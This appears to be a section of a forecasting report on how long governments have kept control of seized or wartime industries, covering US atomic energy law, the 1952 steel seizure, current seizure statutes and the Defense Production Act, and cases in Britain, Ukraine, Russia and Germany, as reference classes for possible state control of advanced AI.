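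Congress spent most of the year after Japan's surrender arguing about who should run the atomic industry. An early bill would have let military officers hold the top posts, and many scientists who had worked on the bomb campaigned against it. Private ownership was hardly an issue, because no company had ever owned the plants.

Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on August 1, 1946, and a civilian Atomic Energy Commission took over from the Army on January 1, 1947. Although the commission was civilian, the act gave the government ownership of all fissionable material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction, and of nearly all the plants that could produce it in quantity. It also made information about weapons and nuclear production secret by default, whoever had discovered it, until the commission released it.

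Unlike the railroad law of 1918, the act set no time limit, which is its most important feature for a forecaster. The government would keep the whole industry unless Congress voted to open part of it, which Congress did after eight years for reactors and eighteen for their fuel.

### The openings of 1954 and 1964

By 1954 the United States had lost its monopoly on basic atomic knowledge, since the Soviet Union had tested a bomb in 1949 and Britain in 1952. Electric companies and equipment makers were also interested in nuclear power, and in December 1953 Eisenhower had proposed sharing peaceful uses of the atom with other countries.

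The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* let private companies build and own reactors under a license from the commission, but the government still owned the fuel. Under section 52, it kept title to all "special nuclear material," meaning plutonium and enriched uranium, and had to compensate any private owner of such material, according to legal notes published by CustomsMobile.

Congress ended the government's compulsory ownership of nuclear fuel in 1964. On August 26, President Johnson (1964), in *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials*, called the new law the most significant change to atomic energy legislation since 1954. Companies had until 1973 to complete the move to private ownership, and from 1969 they could also pay the government to enrich uranium they owned.

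The commission kept its power to license and inspect. Section 20 of the U.S. Congress' *Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act* (1964) preserved its authority over nuclear materials and plants, including exports. By the definitions used here, both openings were partial reversals, because private firms could own what only the state had owned before, but under permanent government controls that had not existed before the war.

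### Selling uranium enrichment

Uranium enrichment raises the share of the isotope that reactors and bombs need. The same basic process can produce both lightly enriched uranium for power plants and highly enriched uranium for bombs, so this part of the industry was harder to open to private companies. In 1975 President Gerald Ford proposed letting them build enrichment plants with government backing, but Congress did not pass the bill.

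The government sold its uranium enrichment business after the Cold War, in a process that took six years. Congress created a government-owned company, the United States Enrichment Corporation (USEC), in the Energy Policy Act of 1992. The Department of Energy transferred its enrichment business to the company in 1993, Congress authorized a sale in 1996, and the Clinton administration chose a public stock offering in July 1998, according to a later U.S. House hearing. *Uranium Enrichment*, a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, says the company became private on July 23, while USEC's timeline gives July 28, when it completed the stock sale. Both dates are almost 52 years after the 1946 act.

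The government received about $1.9 billion from the sale, about $800 million more than it had expected, but it kept most of the business's liabilities. In an earlier report on the planned sale, GAO estimated that the government might pay $17.8 billion or more to meet its obligations from the enrichment program, over nine times what the sale brought in. A buyer was unlikely to take on those costs, so the government probably had to leave them with taxpayers to sell the company.

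The separation was also incomplete because the company, owned by stockholders after the sale, kept buying uranium from Russia as the government's agent, according to GAO. The purchases were part of an arms control agreement under which uranium from dismantled warheads was diluted for use in power plants.

Government Executive (2001) reported that the company's share price had fallen from $14 at the offering to $4.37 on January 2, 2001. Critics argued that the government might have to step back in to save the country's enrichment capacity. The company went bankrupt in 2014 and emerged as Centrus Energy, and since 2019 federal money has paid for its new centrifuges in Ohio. Although the government never formally took the company back, the government is again a main source of money for new enrichment.

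### Weapons work

None of these laws opened weapons work to private ownership. The 1954 act made it a crime for anyone outside the government's program to make or possess an atomic weapon, and that ban still applies. The Department of Energy, which inherited the weapons program, owns the laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore and the Pantex plant in Texas, where workers assemble and dismantle warheads. Contractors run all three, as the University of California ran Los Alamos in 1945.

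The use of private contractors is a poor measure of how much control the government has given up. Companies have operated parts of the nuclear weapons program for a fee for more than eighty years, but they cannot sell the product to anyone else, take the designs elsewhere or buy the plants. Counting private operation as reversal would wrongly imply that nuclear weapons were never under government control.

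### Why atomic energy was different

Three differences between atomic energy and the other wartime industries probably mattered, and they are hard to separate because they all applied at once.

The government had created the atomic industry, so there were no private owners to return it to, as there were with the railroads. The companies involved were contractors who worked for fees and could leave when their contracts ended, as DuPont did at Hanford in 1946. But this cannot fully explain why the government kept the industry, because it also created the synthetic rubber industry and eventually sold it.

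The War Production Board's orders were meant to increase production of certain goods, so they had no use once the war no longer required those goods. The atomic controls were partly meant to keep others from learning how to make nuclear weapons. Ending them too early could not be undone, because nobody can take back a published design. The timing of the openings fits this explanation. Congress opened reactors after other countries had tested bombs, and the commission released much of the basic reactor technology in 1955.

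Rivalry with the Soviet Union also helps explain what the government kept. Japan's surrender ended the need for most war production, but that rivalry lasted another 46 years. It helps explain why the government kept ammunition and aircraft plants, which had few secrets comparable to the bomb's. It also fits the timing of the rubber plant sales, which came only after the Korean War ended.

The government kept control longest in industries whose products it still expected to need for war. Military need is the best-supported explanation for how long it kept control, though a handful of industries is too few to settle the question. Secrecy seems to have determined how strict that control was. Ammunition makers could work for other customers in their own factories, but nobody could set up a private company to make atomic bombs.

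### Does the atomic case belong in the count?

Critics of using this case can point out that the government never took over a private atomic company, because there was none. The case therefore doesn't show whether owners get seized businesses back. On this view, counting atomic energy as a seizure that never ended is a factual error that makes seizures look more permanent than they are.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 revoked private patents on atomic weapons and the production of bomb material, with compensation. It also closed the field to private companies and would have given the government title to any fissionable material a private firm made. The Manhattan Project had already taken land from farm owners around Oak Ridge and Hanford. None of these actions seized a running business, but private owners did lose property and rights, and most never got them back.

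A better reason to consider the nuclear case is that it is the clearest American example of how the government treats a technology that officials regard as a decisive weapon. Congress set no return date and opened the industry part by part, as each part became less sensitive or more useful commercially. It kept weapons work under government control. The value of the example depends on how closely advanced AI resembles nuclear technology, which is a separate question.

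Atomic energy is better kept out of the rate for Frankfurter's 82 dated seizures and put in a second reference class, for technologies the state treats as weapons. Adding it to the 82 as one open case would lower the return rate only from 100 to 99 percent, and the many seizures over strikes would obscure the one case that might matter most. The second class is too small to give a reliable rate, but a forecaster can estimate how likely officials are to put a new technology in it, and then use much longer return times for that part of the forecast.

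The record below uses the common form, with two changes. "Control began" replaces "taken" because these were not seizures, and "ended" means that private firms could own or freely run the business. The atomic entries start with the 1946 act.

| Case | Control began | Ended | To whom | What stayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled Materials Plan | April 1, 1943, in part | By August 31, 1945 | The owners had kept possession | A second plan from 1951 to 1953; priority for defense orders |
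| Geneva steel works | Government-built | June 1946 | U.S. Steel, the wartime operator | A promise to spend on conversion |
| Aluminum plants | Government-built | Mostly 1946, at first on lease | Reynolds and Kaiser | Two new competitors for Alcoa |
| Synthetic rubber plants | Government-built | Spring 1955 for most | Tire, oil and chemical companies | National-security clause |
| Lake City, Radford and Holston ammunition plants | Government-built | Still held, December 2026 | Nobody | Government ownership |
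| Nuclear reactors | August 1, 1946 | August 30, 1954 | Licensed companies | Licensing; government ownership of fuel until 1964 |
| Nuclear fuel | August 1, 1946 | August 26, 1964 | Licensed companies | Licensing; export controls |
| Uranium enrichment | August 1, 1946 | July 1998 | Stockholders of USEC | Most liabilities; the Russian uranium purchase |
| Nuclear weapons | August 1, 1946 | Still held, December 2026 | Nobody | Government ownership; ban on private possession |

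## The 1952 steel seizure and the laws that limit seizure

Congress set no end date when it put atomic energy under government control in 1946. When it let presidents seize private plants, it usually attached conditions, and some laws required the plant's return to its owner after a specified date or event. Truman seized most of the country's steel mills in April 1952 without relying on any such law. The seizure ended after 55 days because the Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to seize the mills.

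### From the order to the ruling

The seizure grew out of a dispute over a union contract. On December 18, 1951, the United Steelworkers gave notice that it would strike at the end of the month. Truman referred the dispute to the Wage Stabilization Board, which controlled wages during the Korean War, and the union put off the strike. The Board's recommendations did not produce a settlement, and on April 4, 1952, the union called a nationwide strike for 12:01 a.m. on April 9.

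| Date in 1952 | What happened | Days since the seizure |
|---|---|---|
| April 8 | Truman orders his Secretary of Commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take the mills | 0 |
| April 9 | Truman reports the seizure to Congress | 1 |
| April 30 | A federal district judge orders Sawyer to give up the mills; an appeals court suspends the order the same day | 22 |
| May 3 | The Supreme Court agrees to hear the case | 25 |
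| May 12 | The two sides argue it | 34 |
| June 2 | The Court rules against Truman | 55 |

Truman's order set no date for returning the mills. It required Sawyer to return each mill to the company it was taken from when he judged that the government no longer needed it for defense and that it would keep running. Truman also told Congress that he would accept whatever it decided about the seizure, but Congress took no action.

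### Why the Court ruled against Truman

Six justices voted against the seizure and three for it. Justice Hugo Black's majority opinion began from the rule that a president's power must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. Two statutes allowed the president to take property, but the government admitted it had not met their conditions. It called the procedure in one of them, the Defense Production Act, "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis. In 1947, Congress had also considered letting presidents seize plants to stop strikes, and the House had rejected the idea by more than three to one.

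Black found no such power in the Constitution either. He wrote that commanding the armed forces does not include taking private property to keep a labor dispute from stopping production. The president's duty to carry out the laws did not authorize the seizure, because Truman had made the policy himself and then told an official to carry it out.

The Court also had to choose between ending the seizure and leaving the companies to sue for money afterwards. Black noted that earlier rulings cast doubt on whether owners could recover money for an unlawful taking, and that the damage to a running business would be very hard to measure. If the companies had clearly been entitled to compensation, the government would have had a stronger argument for keeping the mills during the lawsuit.

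The other five justices in the majority each wrote separately, and some left more room for a future seizure than Black did. Frankfurter declined to say what he would think of a short seizure that ended automatically unless Congress approved it. Truman's order had no automatic end, but a later president could easily add one. Justice Tom Clark thought the Constitution gave presidents extensive power in a grave emergency, and he voted against Truman only because Congress had already set procedures for this kind of crisis.

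### Jackson's three categories

Later courts have relied on Justice Robert Jackson's opinion more than on Black's. He argued that a president's power depends on what Congress has done about the subject, and he sorted cases into three groups:

1. Congress has authorized the action. The president's power is then at its greatest, and a court will almost always uphold a seizure.
2. Congress has neither authorized nor forbidden it. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight," where the outcome is likely to depend on events more than on legal theory.
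3. The action conflicts with what Congress wants. The president then has only his own constitutional powers, less any that Congress has over the subject.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the third group. Congress had provided three ways to deal with such problems: seizing a plant that did not fill a compulsory government order, condemning property through the courts, and delaying a strike by injunction under the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947. Truman had used none of them. Jackson also objected that if the Court approved a seizure that rested on no statute, nobody could know "on what contingency it would end." A statute can specify when the owner gets the property back.

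### The dissent

Chief Justice Fred Vinson, joined by Justices Stanley Reed and Sherman Minton, argued that Truman had kept the mills running only until Congress could decide what to do. He compared the seizure to a court order that keeps things as they are during a lawsuit. The country had suffered more than 108,000 casualties in Korea, and Congress had appropriated $130 billion for defense and military aid since the war began. Without steel, the president could not carry out those programs. Vinson also quoted Jackson's own defense of the 1941 seizure of North American Aviation, made when Jackson was Attorney General.

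The justices disagreed most about how to interpret Congress's silence. The majority took the 1947 vote as a refusal to give presidents this power. Vinson answered that no statute forbade the seizure, and that Truman had already delayed the strike by 99 days, while Taft-Hartley would have delayed it by at most 80.

Vinson's account of the seizure as a stopgap has a practical weakness, because Congress had nearly eight weeks to approve or end it and did neither. If the Court had upheld the seizure, Truman could have kept the mills until the companies and the union settled. He had seized the railroads in August 1950 and held them for almost 21 months because their labor dispute remained unsettled.

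### The strike that followed

The government gave up the mills on June 2 and the steelworkers went on strike. On June 10 Truman asked Congress for authority to seize the mills again. Congress refused and urged him to use Taft-Hartley, but he did not. The strike ended on July 24, after 53 days.

American mills made about 105 million tons of raw steel in 1951, 93 million in 1952, and 112 million in 1953. The strike probably reduced 1952 output by more than the 11 percent drop from 1951, since the industry was expanding. The fighting in Korea went on for another year, so the stoppage did not cripple the war effort as Truman's order had warned it would. But the ruling had not settled the labor dispute, and the country lost the production that the seizure had protected.

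The four entries for the case are:

- Taken: April 8, 1952.
- Returned: June 2, 1952.
- To whom: the same companies.
- What stayed: nothing at the mills, because the Supreme Court had barred Sawyer from changing wages while the case was pending.

This was a full reversal, and the ruling made later seizures without a statute much harder to defend.

### What 55 days shows about speed

The steel seizure was shorter than the 104-day median for the 71 seizures from 1941 to 1952 that Frankfurter listed, but adding it to his list would lower the median by only half a day. Its length depended on the courts, which took 22 days to issue the first ruling and another 33 to issue the final one. That is very fast for a constitutional case.

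Truman had not decided to return the mills when the seizure ended after 55 days, so 55 days is only a minimum for how long he would have chosen to keep them. In a forecast of how long governments choose to keep what they seize, counting the steel case as an ordinary return would make presidents look quicker to give property back than they were.

The steel seizure was also unusual in its legal basis. Frankfurter's appendix in the U.S. Supreme Court ruling lists no specific statute for 13 of the 71 seizures. Ten of those 13 began after Congress declared war in December 1941, which gave the president a stronger claim. The other three began between June and October 1941, lasted 23, 60 and 136 days, and ended without a court order.

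Owners rarely got their property back by going to court. Frankfurter notes that the validity of six seizures on his list was challenged, and he attributes none of the returns to a court order. Montgomery Ward won a lower-court ruling against the December 1944 seizure, but an appeals court upheld the seizure under the 1943 statute, and the government kept the company's property until October 1945.

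Truman might have been able to seize the mills lawfully. Clark pointed out that the Selective Service Act of 1948 let the president place compulsory orders for defense goods and seize a plant that "refuses or fails" to fill them. The government never explained why it had not tried this. The process could have been quick, since Clark found that in 1918 the War Department had apparently seized the Mosler Safe Company on the day it issued a compulsory order. A president who follows such a procedure is in Jackson's first group, where a court is unlikely to order a return. The 55 days are therefore weak evidence of how long an authorized seizure would last.

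### How Congress wrote the return into the law

The first appendix to Frankfurter's opinion summarizes 18 legal provisions for seizing industrial property, from 1862 to 1951. Some set a date when the president's power to make new seizures expires. Others limit how long the government can keep property it has already seized, which is more useful to an owner.

| Law | Limit in the law | What happened |
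|---|---|---|
| Railroad and Telegraph Act, 1862 | No longer than necessary to suppress the rebellion | The railroads seized in May 1862 went back in August 1865 |
| Army Appropriations Act, 1916 | None, but only for use in time of war | Wilson used it for the railroads in 1917 and Truman in 1948 and 1950 |
| Emergency Shipping Fund Act, 1917 | Six months after peace with Germany | Congress repealed the power in June 1920 |
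| Resolution on telephones, telegraphs, cables and radio, July 1918 | "during the continuance of the present war" | Congress repealed it, and control ended in July 1919 |
| War Labor Disputes Act, 1943 | Return within 60 days after the plant regains its "productive efficiency"; no operation more than six months after hostilities end | The last seizure ended on June 30, 1947 |
| Selective Service Act, 1948 | None | Truman did not use it in 1952 |

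The limits tied to peace with Germany were very loose. Under the 1917 act, the government could have kept a seized shipyard until May 1922, six months after the United States proclaimed that peace. Congress repealed both powers well before they would have expired.

Frankfurter wrote that Congress had always limited the power to seize, either to a set period or to a defined emergency, or had soon repealed it. But his own table gives "no time limit" for eight of the 18 provisions. Most of those eight apply only in wartime or after an owner has refused an order, which limits when a seizure can start but does little to limit how long it can last. A war can also continue in law for years after the fighting has stopped. When Truman seized the railroads in 1948, almost three years after Japan's surrender, he relied on a wartime power that was still in force because the Second World War had not formally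 ended.

### Did time limits shorten seizures?

Frankfurter's second appendix gives the statute each president cited, so the 71 seizures since 1941 can be compared by the kind of law behind them.

| Authority cited | Seizures | Median days to return | Returned within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A law with a time limit (the 1943 act or the 1940 draft law it amended) | 53 | 103 | 46 (87%) |
| Only laws without a time limit | 5 | 635 | 2 (40%) |
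| No specific statute | 13 | 136 | 9 (69%) |

On these figures, seizures under time-limited laws ended much sooner than seizures without a statute. But all 53 seizures under those laws began after June 1943, when the end of the war was closer, and many ended only because peace came. Eleven of the 13 without a statute began in June 1943 or earlier.

A fairer comparison uses only the 29 seizures that began at least a year before Japan surrendered, so that each had a full year of wartime in which it could end. Within a year, the government returned 9 of the 14 seized under time-limited laws (64 percent) and 10 of the other 15 (67 percent), which is practically the same. The median length was greater under time-limited laws, 164 days against 136, but the groups are too small for that difference to mean much.

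The 60-day rule of 1943 seems to have had little effect. Of the 53 seizures under time-limited laws, 36 lasted more than 60 days. At Farrell Cheek Steel in Sandusky, Ohio, the strike ended on the day of the seizure, September 23, 1944, but the government kept the plant for 339 days. The president decided when a plant had recovered its efficiency, and an owner who disagreed had no obvious way to prove him wrong.

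A fixed end date worked better, though it mattered only for seizures that had already lasted a long time. The government kept the soft-coal mines until June 30, 1947, the last day the law allowed. It seized the railroads in 1950 under the 1916 act, which set no end date, and kept them for 635 days. A forecaster should therefore treat a statutory end date as a maximum and estimate the likely length from the dispute.

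### The seizure powers in force in December 2026

The Defense Production Act is the best-known of the current laws, and the Pentagon threatened to use it against the AI company Anthropic in 2026, but it no longer contains a general power to seize property. Title II of the original act let the president requisition equipment, materials and some facilities needed immediately for defense, after trying all other reasonable ways of getting them. In 1951 Congress limited this power mostly to movable property and required the government to go to court to take land and buildings. Congress let Title II expire in 1953, along with the powers over wages, prices, labor disputes and credit, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that monitors federal spending.

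The Defense Production Act (DPA) is now a law on production controls. Title I lets the president require companies to accept federal contracts and put them ahead of other work, and Title III lets the president offer financial incentives to expand production, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Neither title gives the government possession of a company.

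Most of the act also has an expiry date, which Congress keeps moving. In December 2025 Congress extended it from January 30 to September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). A draft of the next stopgap spending law from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) moved the date to December 11. The president signed that law on September 2, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). The final law almost certainly kept the extension, because the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) announced up to $150 million of Title III money on October 8, after the previous expiry date. As of December 5, 2026, the act's main powers were therefore due to expire in six days unless Congress renewed them again.

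Congress will probably renew the expiring provisions of the Defense Production Act, at once or after a gap. Taxpayers for Common Sense counts at least 53 renewals since 1950 and two lapses in the last 40 years, one from October 1990 to August 1991 and one from October to November 2025. According to the law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*, agencies could not issue new contracts with priority ratings during the second lapse, but work under existing rated contracts continued, and agencies could arguably place new orders under some of them. A forecaster should not record a lapse like that as the end of government control. Four provisions never expire, including the review of foreign takeovers and the protection from lawsuits for companies that follow the act's orders.

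The actual seizure powers are in older and less famous laws:

| Power | When the president can use it | End date |
|---|---|---|
| Selective Service Act of 1948, section 18 | A company refuses or fails to fill a compulsory defense order | None |
| Title 10 of the U.S. Code, which covers the armed forces: factories | In war or when war is imminent, if the owner refuses a compulsory order | None |
| Title 10: transport systems | In time of war | None |
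| Communications Act, section 606: radio | After proclaiming a war, a threat of war or another national emergency | None |
| Communications Act, section 606: telephone and other wires | After proclaiming a war or threat of war | Six months after the war or threat ends, or sooner if Congress says so |
| Federal Power Act, section 16: dams and power plants under federal license | When the president believes the safety of the United States demands it | When the president no longer considers control necessary |

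The two powers in Title 10 descend from the 1916 laws that Wilson used. Congress can change any of these provisions in an annual defense bill, so it is safest to check the current U.S. Code before relying on them.

Section 18 of the Selective Service Act is the broadest of these laws in peacetime, because it requires neither a war nor a declared emergency. Section 9 of the 1940 draft law covered only owners who refused an order. In 1948 Congress added failure to fill an order, which covers a company that tries and cannot. But the order must be for "articles or materials" that Congress has authorized the government to buy exclusively for the armed forces or the atomic program. A company that mainly sells services, or sells the same product to everyone, could argue that the section does not apply. The section has no rule for returning a seized plant.

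### Paying the owners

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" for private property that it takes for public use, however briefly. Under many of the laws in Frankfurter's table, the president first set an amount. An owner who thought it too low could take part of it, usually 75 percent, and sue for more. The government therefore did not have to agree on a price before seizing the property, and a dispute over money did not force it to return it.

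Compensation also depends on whether the seizure was lawful. Douglas argued that only Congress can authorize a seizure, beforehand or afterward, because only Congress can raise the money to pay for it. He cited the Court's 1920 ruling that the government owes compensation only if Congress, or an official it had empowered, authorized the taking. An owner whose plant is seized under a statute can expect payment but will probably have to wait for the president to return the plant. If no statute supports the seizure, a court may order a quick return, as it did in 1952, but the owner may find it harder to recover money for the time the government held the plant.

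## Wartime control in other countries

U.S. presidents returned every business on Frankfurter's list whose seizure has a known end date, and half of those seized from 1941 onward went back within 104 days. Other governments have been slower and less consistent. Britain took over its railways and coal mines in both world wars, returned them after the first and nationalized them after the second. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, governments on both sides have taken control of strategic companies, and few of the owners have got them back.

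### British railways and mines, 1914 to 1921

The British government took control of the railways on August 4, 1914, the day it entered the war. It used an 1871 law that limited each warrant to one week, and ministers kept renewing the warrants until Parliament passed a new law in 1919. A committee of the companies' general managers ran the lines, and the government guaranteed the companies their 1913 net earnings, much as the American government later guaranteed prewar income.

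Some ministers did not plan to give the railways back. During the election campaign of December 1918, Winston Churchill, then Minister of Munitions, said that the government had decided to nationalize them. The transport bill of 1919 would have let ministers buy railways by order, but Parliament removed that power. The final act, of August 15, 1919, let the government keep the railways for up to two more years. It kept them for the full two years, until August 15, 1921, which was 1,008 days after the armistice, compared with 476 days for the American railroads.

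Britain's railway companies got their lines back in August 1921. Four days later, a new law required about 120 of them to merge into four from January 1923 and gave them £60 million to settle their claims. The common claim that the railways returned in merged form is therefore slightly wrong, although most of the original companies had less than two years left.

The coal mines came closer to staying public. The government took over the South Wales mines in December 1916 and the rest in March 1917. In 1919 seven of the thirteen members of a royal commission, including its chairman, the judge John Sankey, favored public ownership, but the Prime Minister, David Lloyd George, rejected it.

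Parliament then set August 31, 1921, as the end of control, but export prices collapsed and the mines began losing the government large sums, so it moved the date up to March 31. The owners immediately cut wages and locked out about a million miners who would not accept the cuts. Losses had made the American railroads harder to return, but the British government passed its losses on to the mine owners and the miners.

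### Why the same industries stayed public after 1945

The British government took control of the railways again on September 1, 1939, two days before it declared war. From 1941 it paid the companies a fixed sum of about £43 million a year and kept any surplus. In June 1942 a new Ministry of Fuel and Power took charge of the mines through regional controllers, while the owners kept control of the finances and continued to employ the managers.

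Labour members of Parliament wanted the government to nationalize the mines during the war. Churchill, by then Prime Minister of a coalition that included Labour, refused in October 1943. He said that control would continue until a new Parliament had been elected and had decided on the industry's future.

Labour won the July 1945 election with 393 of the 640 seats. Its manifesto had promised public ownership of fuel and power, inland transport, and iron and steel. The state took over the mines on January 1, 1947, and the railways on January 1, 1948, and compensated the owners in government stock.

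Historians attribute the change mainly to the election, Labour's existing program and the poor condition of the assets. The program alone cannot explain it, because Labour had already called for public ownership of railways and mines in 1918. It won only 57 seats that year, and the coalition that governed afterward depended on Conservative votes.

The assets were in bad shape. Coal output fell from about 231 million tons in 1939 to 183 million in 1945, and that year a committee of mining engineers reported that the industry needed to merge its pits and re-equip them on a large scale. Hugh Dalton, Labour's finance minister, called the railways "a very poor bag of physical assets" when he defended the terms for their shareholders. But the railways were also worn down after the First World War, so poor condition does not distinguish the two cases well either, whereas the election does.

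The condition of the assets seems to have mattered more to how long public ownership lasted. When the Conservatives returned to power in 1951, they kept the mines and railways but sold most of the steel industry and many of the nationalized trucks, which private buyers wanted. Steel may also have been easier to sell because the state had owned it for only a few months when the government changed.

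Wartime control must have made nationalization easier, because by 1945 the railway companies had relied on a fixed government payment for years. But control was not necessary, since Labour also nationalized the Bank of England, which the government had not taken over during the war. A forecaster who records the controlled industries as wartime seizures that never ended will therefore overstate the war's effect.

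The government sold the mines at the end of 1994 and the railways between then and 1997. It has been taking passenger train operators back into public ownership since 2025.

Britain also had less need for the short seizures that fill Frankfurter's list. A wartime order of July 1940 banned most strikes and sent disputes to compulsory arbitration, so ministers did not have to seize a plant to settle one. Strikes still happened, but Britain had other ways to handle the kind of dispute that led to most American seizures. The 104-day median is therefore a poor comparison for the British industries. A better one is the American railroads, which the government took in 1917 for their output and held for 794 days. Britain held its industries more than three times as long.

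### Short Brothers and Power Jets

Britain also took over single companies. In March 1943 Stafford Cripps, the Minister of Aircraft Production, used a defense regulation to acquire all the shares of Short Brothers, which was building the Stirling bomber too slowly. The shareholders sued over the price. In 1948 the country's highest court, the House of Lords, ruled that they could claim only the market price of their individual shares, although control of the whole company was worth more.

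The reason for seizing Short Brothers had disappeared by 1945, but the British government kept the company. It moved the work to Belfast, where Short Brothers became one of the largest employers, and closing or selling it would have cost jobs in a poor region. In October 1989 the government sold the company to the Canadian manufacturer Bombardier for £30 million, after taking on hundreds of millions of pounds of its debts and losses. The United States, by contrast, gave up control of Brewster Aeronautical, a badly run aircraft maker, after 32 days, leaving it with new management and the same shareholders.

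Power Jets, the company the engineer Frank Whittle founded to develop his jet engine, never returned to private hands. Cripps took it over in the spring of 1944 for about £135,500. The directors agreed to the sale knowing the government could force it. Established engine makers did not want a state-owned competitor, so in 1946 the government turned the company into a research laboratory, and Whittle and many of his engineers left. The government kept the research team while other manufacturers went on building jet engines privately, which is nearly the reverse of what the American government did with the atomic bomb.

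| Business | Taken | Returned | To whom | What stayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railways, First World War | Aug. 4, 1914 | Aug. 15, 1921 (2,568 days) | The same companies | A compulsory merger into four companies |
| Coal mines, First World War | March 1, 1917; South Wales in December 1916 | March 31, 1921 (1,491 days) | The owners | A government mines department; a welfare levy on coal |
| Railways, Second World War | Sept. 1, 1939 | 1994 to 1997 | New private companies | Regulation; passenger services returning to public ownership since 2025 |
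| Coal mines, Second World War | June 1942 | December 1994 | New private companies | State ownership of unmined coal |
| Short Brothers | March 1943 | October 1989 | Bombardier | Not recorded |
| Power Jets | Spring 1944 | Never | Nobody | A government research laboratory |

### Ukraine's five companies

On November 6, 2022, Ukraine's military command took shares in five companies under the country's martial law rules and gave them to the Ministry of Defense. The companies were the oil producer Ukrnafta, the refinery company Ukrtatnafta, the aircraft engine maker Motor Sich, the truck maker AvtoKrAZ and the transformer maker Zaporizhtransformator. The state already owned just over half of Ukrnafta, so it took only the minority shareholders' shares in that company.

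The law treats the taking as temporary but does not guarantee that owners will get their property back. Once martial law ends, the state must compensate the former owners, and an owner can ask a court to return the property in exchange for the compensation. Officials said in 2022 that the owners would get either the shares or their value.

On July 1, 2025, martial law was still in force and the state still held all five, so its control has lasted at least 31 months. This does not show whether Ukraine will return them, because it would not be forced to decide until martial law ended.

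The old owners are less likely to get their companies back than one would expect from the law alone. Several were in serious trouble with the state for other reasons. Investigators had arrested Motor Sich's president, Vyacheslav Bohuslayev, on suspicion of helping Russia two weeks before the seizure. The businesses are also changing. Ukrnafta expanded under state control and bought Shell's filling stations in Ukraine in 2025, so a court would have trouble restoring the company the minority shareholders lost.

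All five takings came from one decision on one day, so, as with the American coal mines, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to five.

### Russia's "temporary management"

On April 25, 2023, President Vladimir Putin signed a decree that lets Russia put the local assets of companies from "unfriendly" countries under temporary management. A state agency or a person the president names votes the shares, while the foreign company keeps legal title. The decree's stated purpose is to respond to the seizure of Russian property abroad. Its first targets were the Russian power companies of Fortum, a Finnish utility, and Uniper, a German one.

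The word "temporary" has covered very different outcomes:

- Ariston, an Italian maker of water heaters, lost control of its Russian unit to a Gazprom subsidiary on April 26, 2024. Putin returned it by decree on March 26, 2025, after 334 days.
- The French food company Danone lost control of its Russian dairy business on July 16, 2023. Putin lifted the order in March 2024, and by May Danone had sold the business to a Russian buyer.
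- Fortum's power plants were still under temporary management on July 1, 2025, after 26 months.

The Russian government returned Danone's business after eight months of state control, and Danone sold it about two months later. Danone could sell only with the government's approval, and Russia's rules required foreign sellers to accept no more than half of the appraised value. Because Danone had little real choice, a forecaster should record the outcome as a sale, not a full reversal.

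Ariston is the only clean return of the three. The Italian government had protested to Russia's ambassador, but Russia gave no reason for the return in its decree, so it is unclear whether diplomacy worked or how another owner could get the same result. Russia was still using the power on October 16, 2026, when it put more European companies' assets, including those of a German company, under state management, according to ntv's *Putin stellt Vermögen europäischer Firmen unter Staatsverwaltung* (2026).

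### Germany's trusteeships over Gazprom's and Rosneft's units

Germany took control of the local units of two Russian state companies in 2022, and the two cases have gone in different directions.

Gazprom Germania supplied much of Germany's gas. In the spring of 2022 Gazprom transferred it to another Russian company, which tried to liquidate it. In April the economics ministry put the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator, in charge as trustee. Russia then imposed sanctions on the company, since renamed Securing Energy for Europe (SEFE). According to the ministry's account, BMWK (2022), banks and business partners also pulled back because they could not tell who owned it.

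In November 2022 the government therefore reduced SEFE's share capital to zero, which wiped out the old shareholder's stake, and put in €225.6 million of new capital to become the sole owner. The old shareholder was entitled to compensation at the market value of its shares, but that value must have been small because the company was over-indebted. The trusteeship had failed after about seven months because customers and lenders would not deal with a company whose legal status was uncertain, even though the government was running it.

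The German government has approved returning SEFE to private ownership, though not to Gazprom, either by direct sale or on the stock exchange. European Union rules require the government to cut its stake to no more than 25 percent plus one share by 2028, according to Börsvärlden's *Germany plans privatization of former Gazprom unit*. *Börsen-Zeitung узнала о планах властей Германии продать бывшую "дочку" "Газпрома"* (2026), in the Russian state newspaper Российская газета, puts SEFE's value at about €6 billion, relying on the German financial daily Börsen-Zeitung.

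Uniper faces the same limit by the end of 2028. Brendel and Henning (2026), in *Berlin Kicks Off Uniper Sale as It Eyes Utility Mega-Deal*, report that Germany invited buyers to declare their interest by June 12, 2026. Fortum, then its owner, accepted the rescue of Uniper, so this was not a seizure. The case is still useful evidence about the deadline, because Germany started both sales with more than two years left. The European limit was a condition of approving the state aid, so a body outside the German government can enforce it.

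Even if Germany meets the deadline, SEFE will be only a partial reversal. Under German company law, a shareholder with more than a quarter of the votes can block major decisions such as changes to the company's articles, so 25 percent plus one share is just enough to give the government a veto.

The German units of Rosneft, Russia's largest oil company, are still under trusteeship. They have 12 percent of Germany's refining capacity, including a majority stake in the refinery at Schwedt, which supplies the northeast and Berlin's airport. The German government appointed the Bundesnetzagentur as trustee on September 16, 2022, and a federal court upheld the order in March 2023. Rosneft remains the legal owner but cannot give the managers instructions.

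Short terms do not shorten state control if the official who wants to keep the property can also renew them. Germany's energy law allowed a trusteeship of only six months at a time, but by September 2025 the government had extended the trusteeship six times, according to *Germany* (2025), an analysis by the Polish research institute OSW. Britain's one-week railway warrants did not shorten control either.

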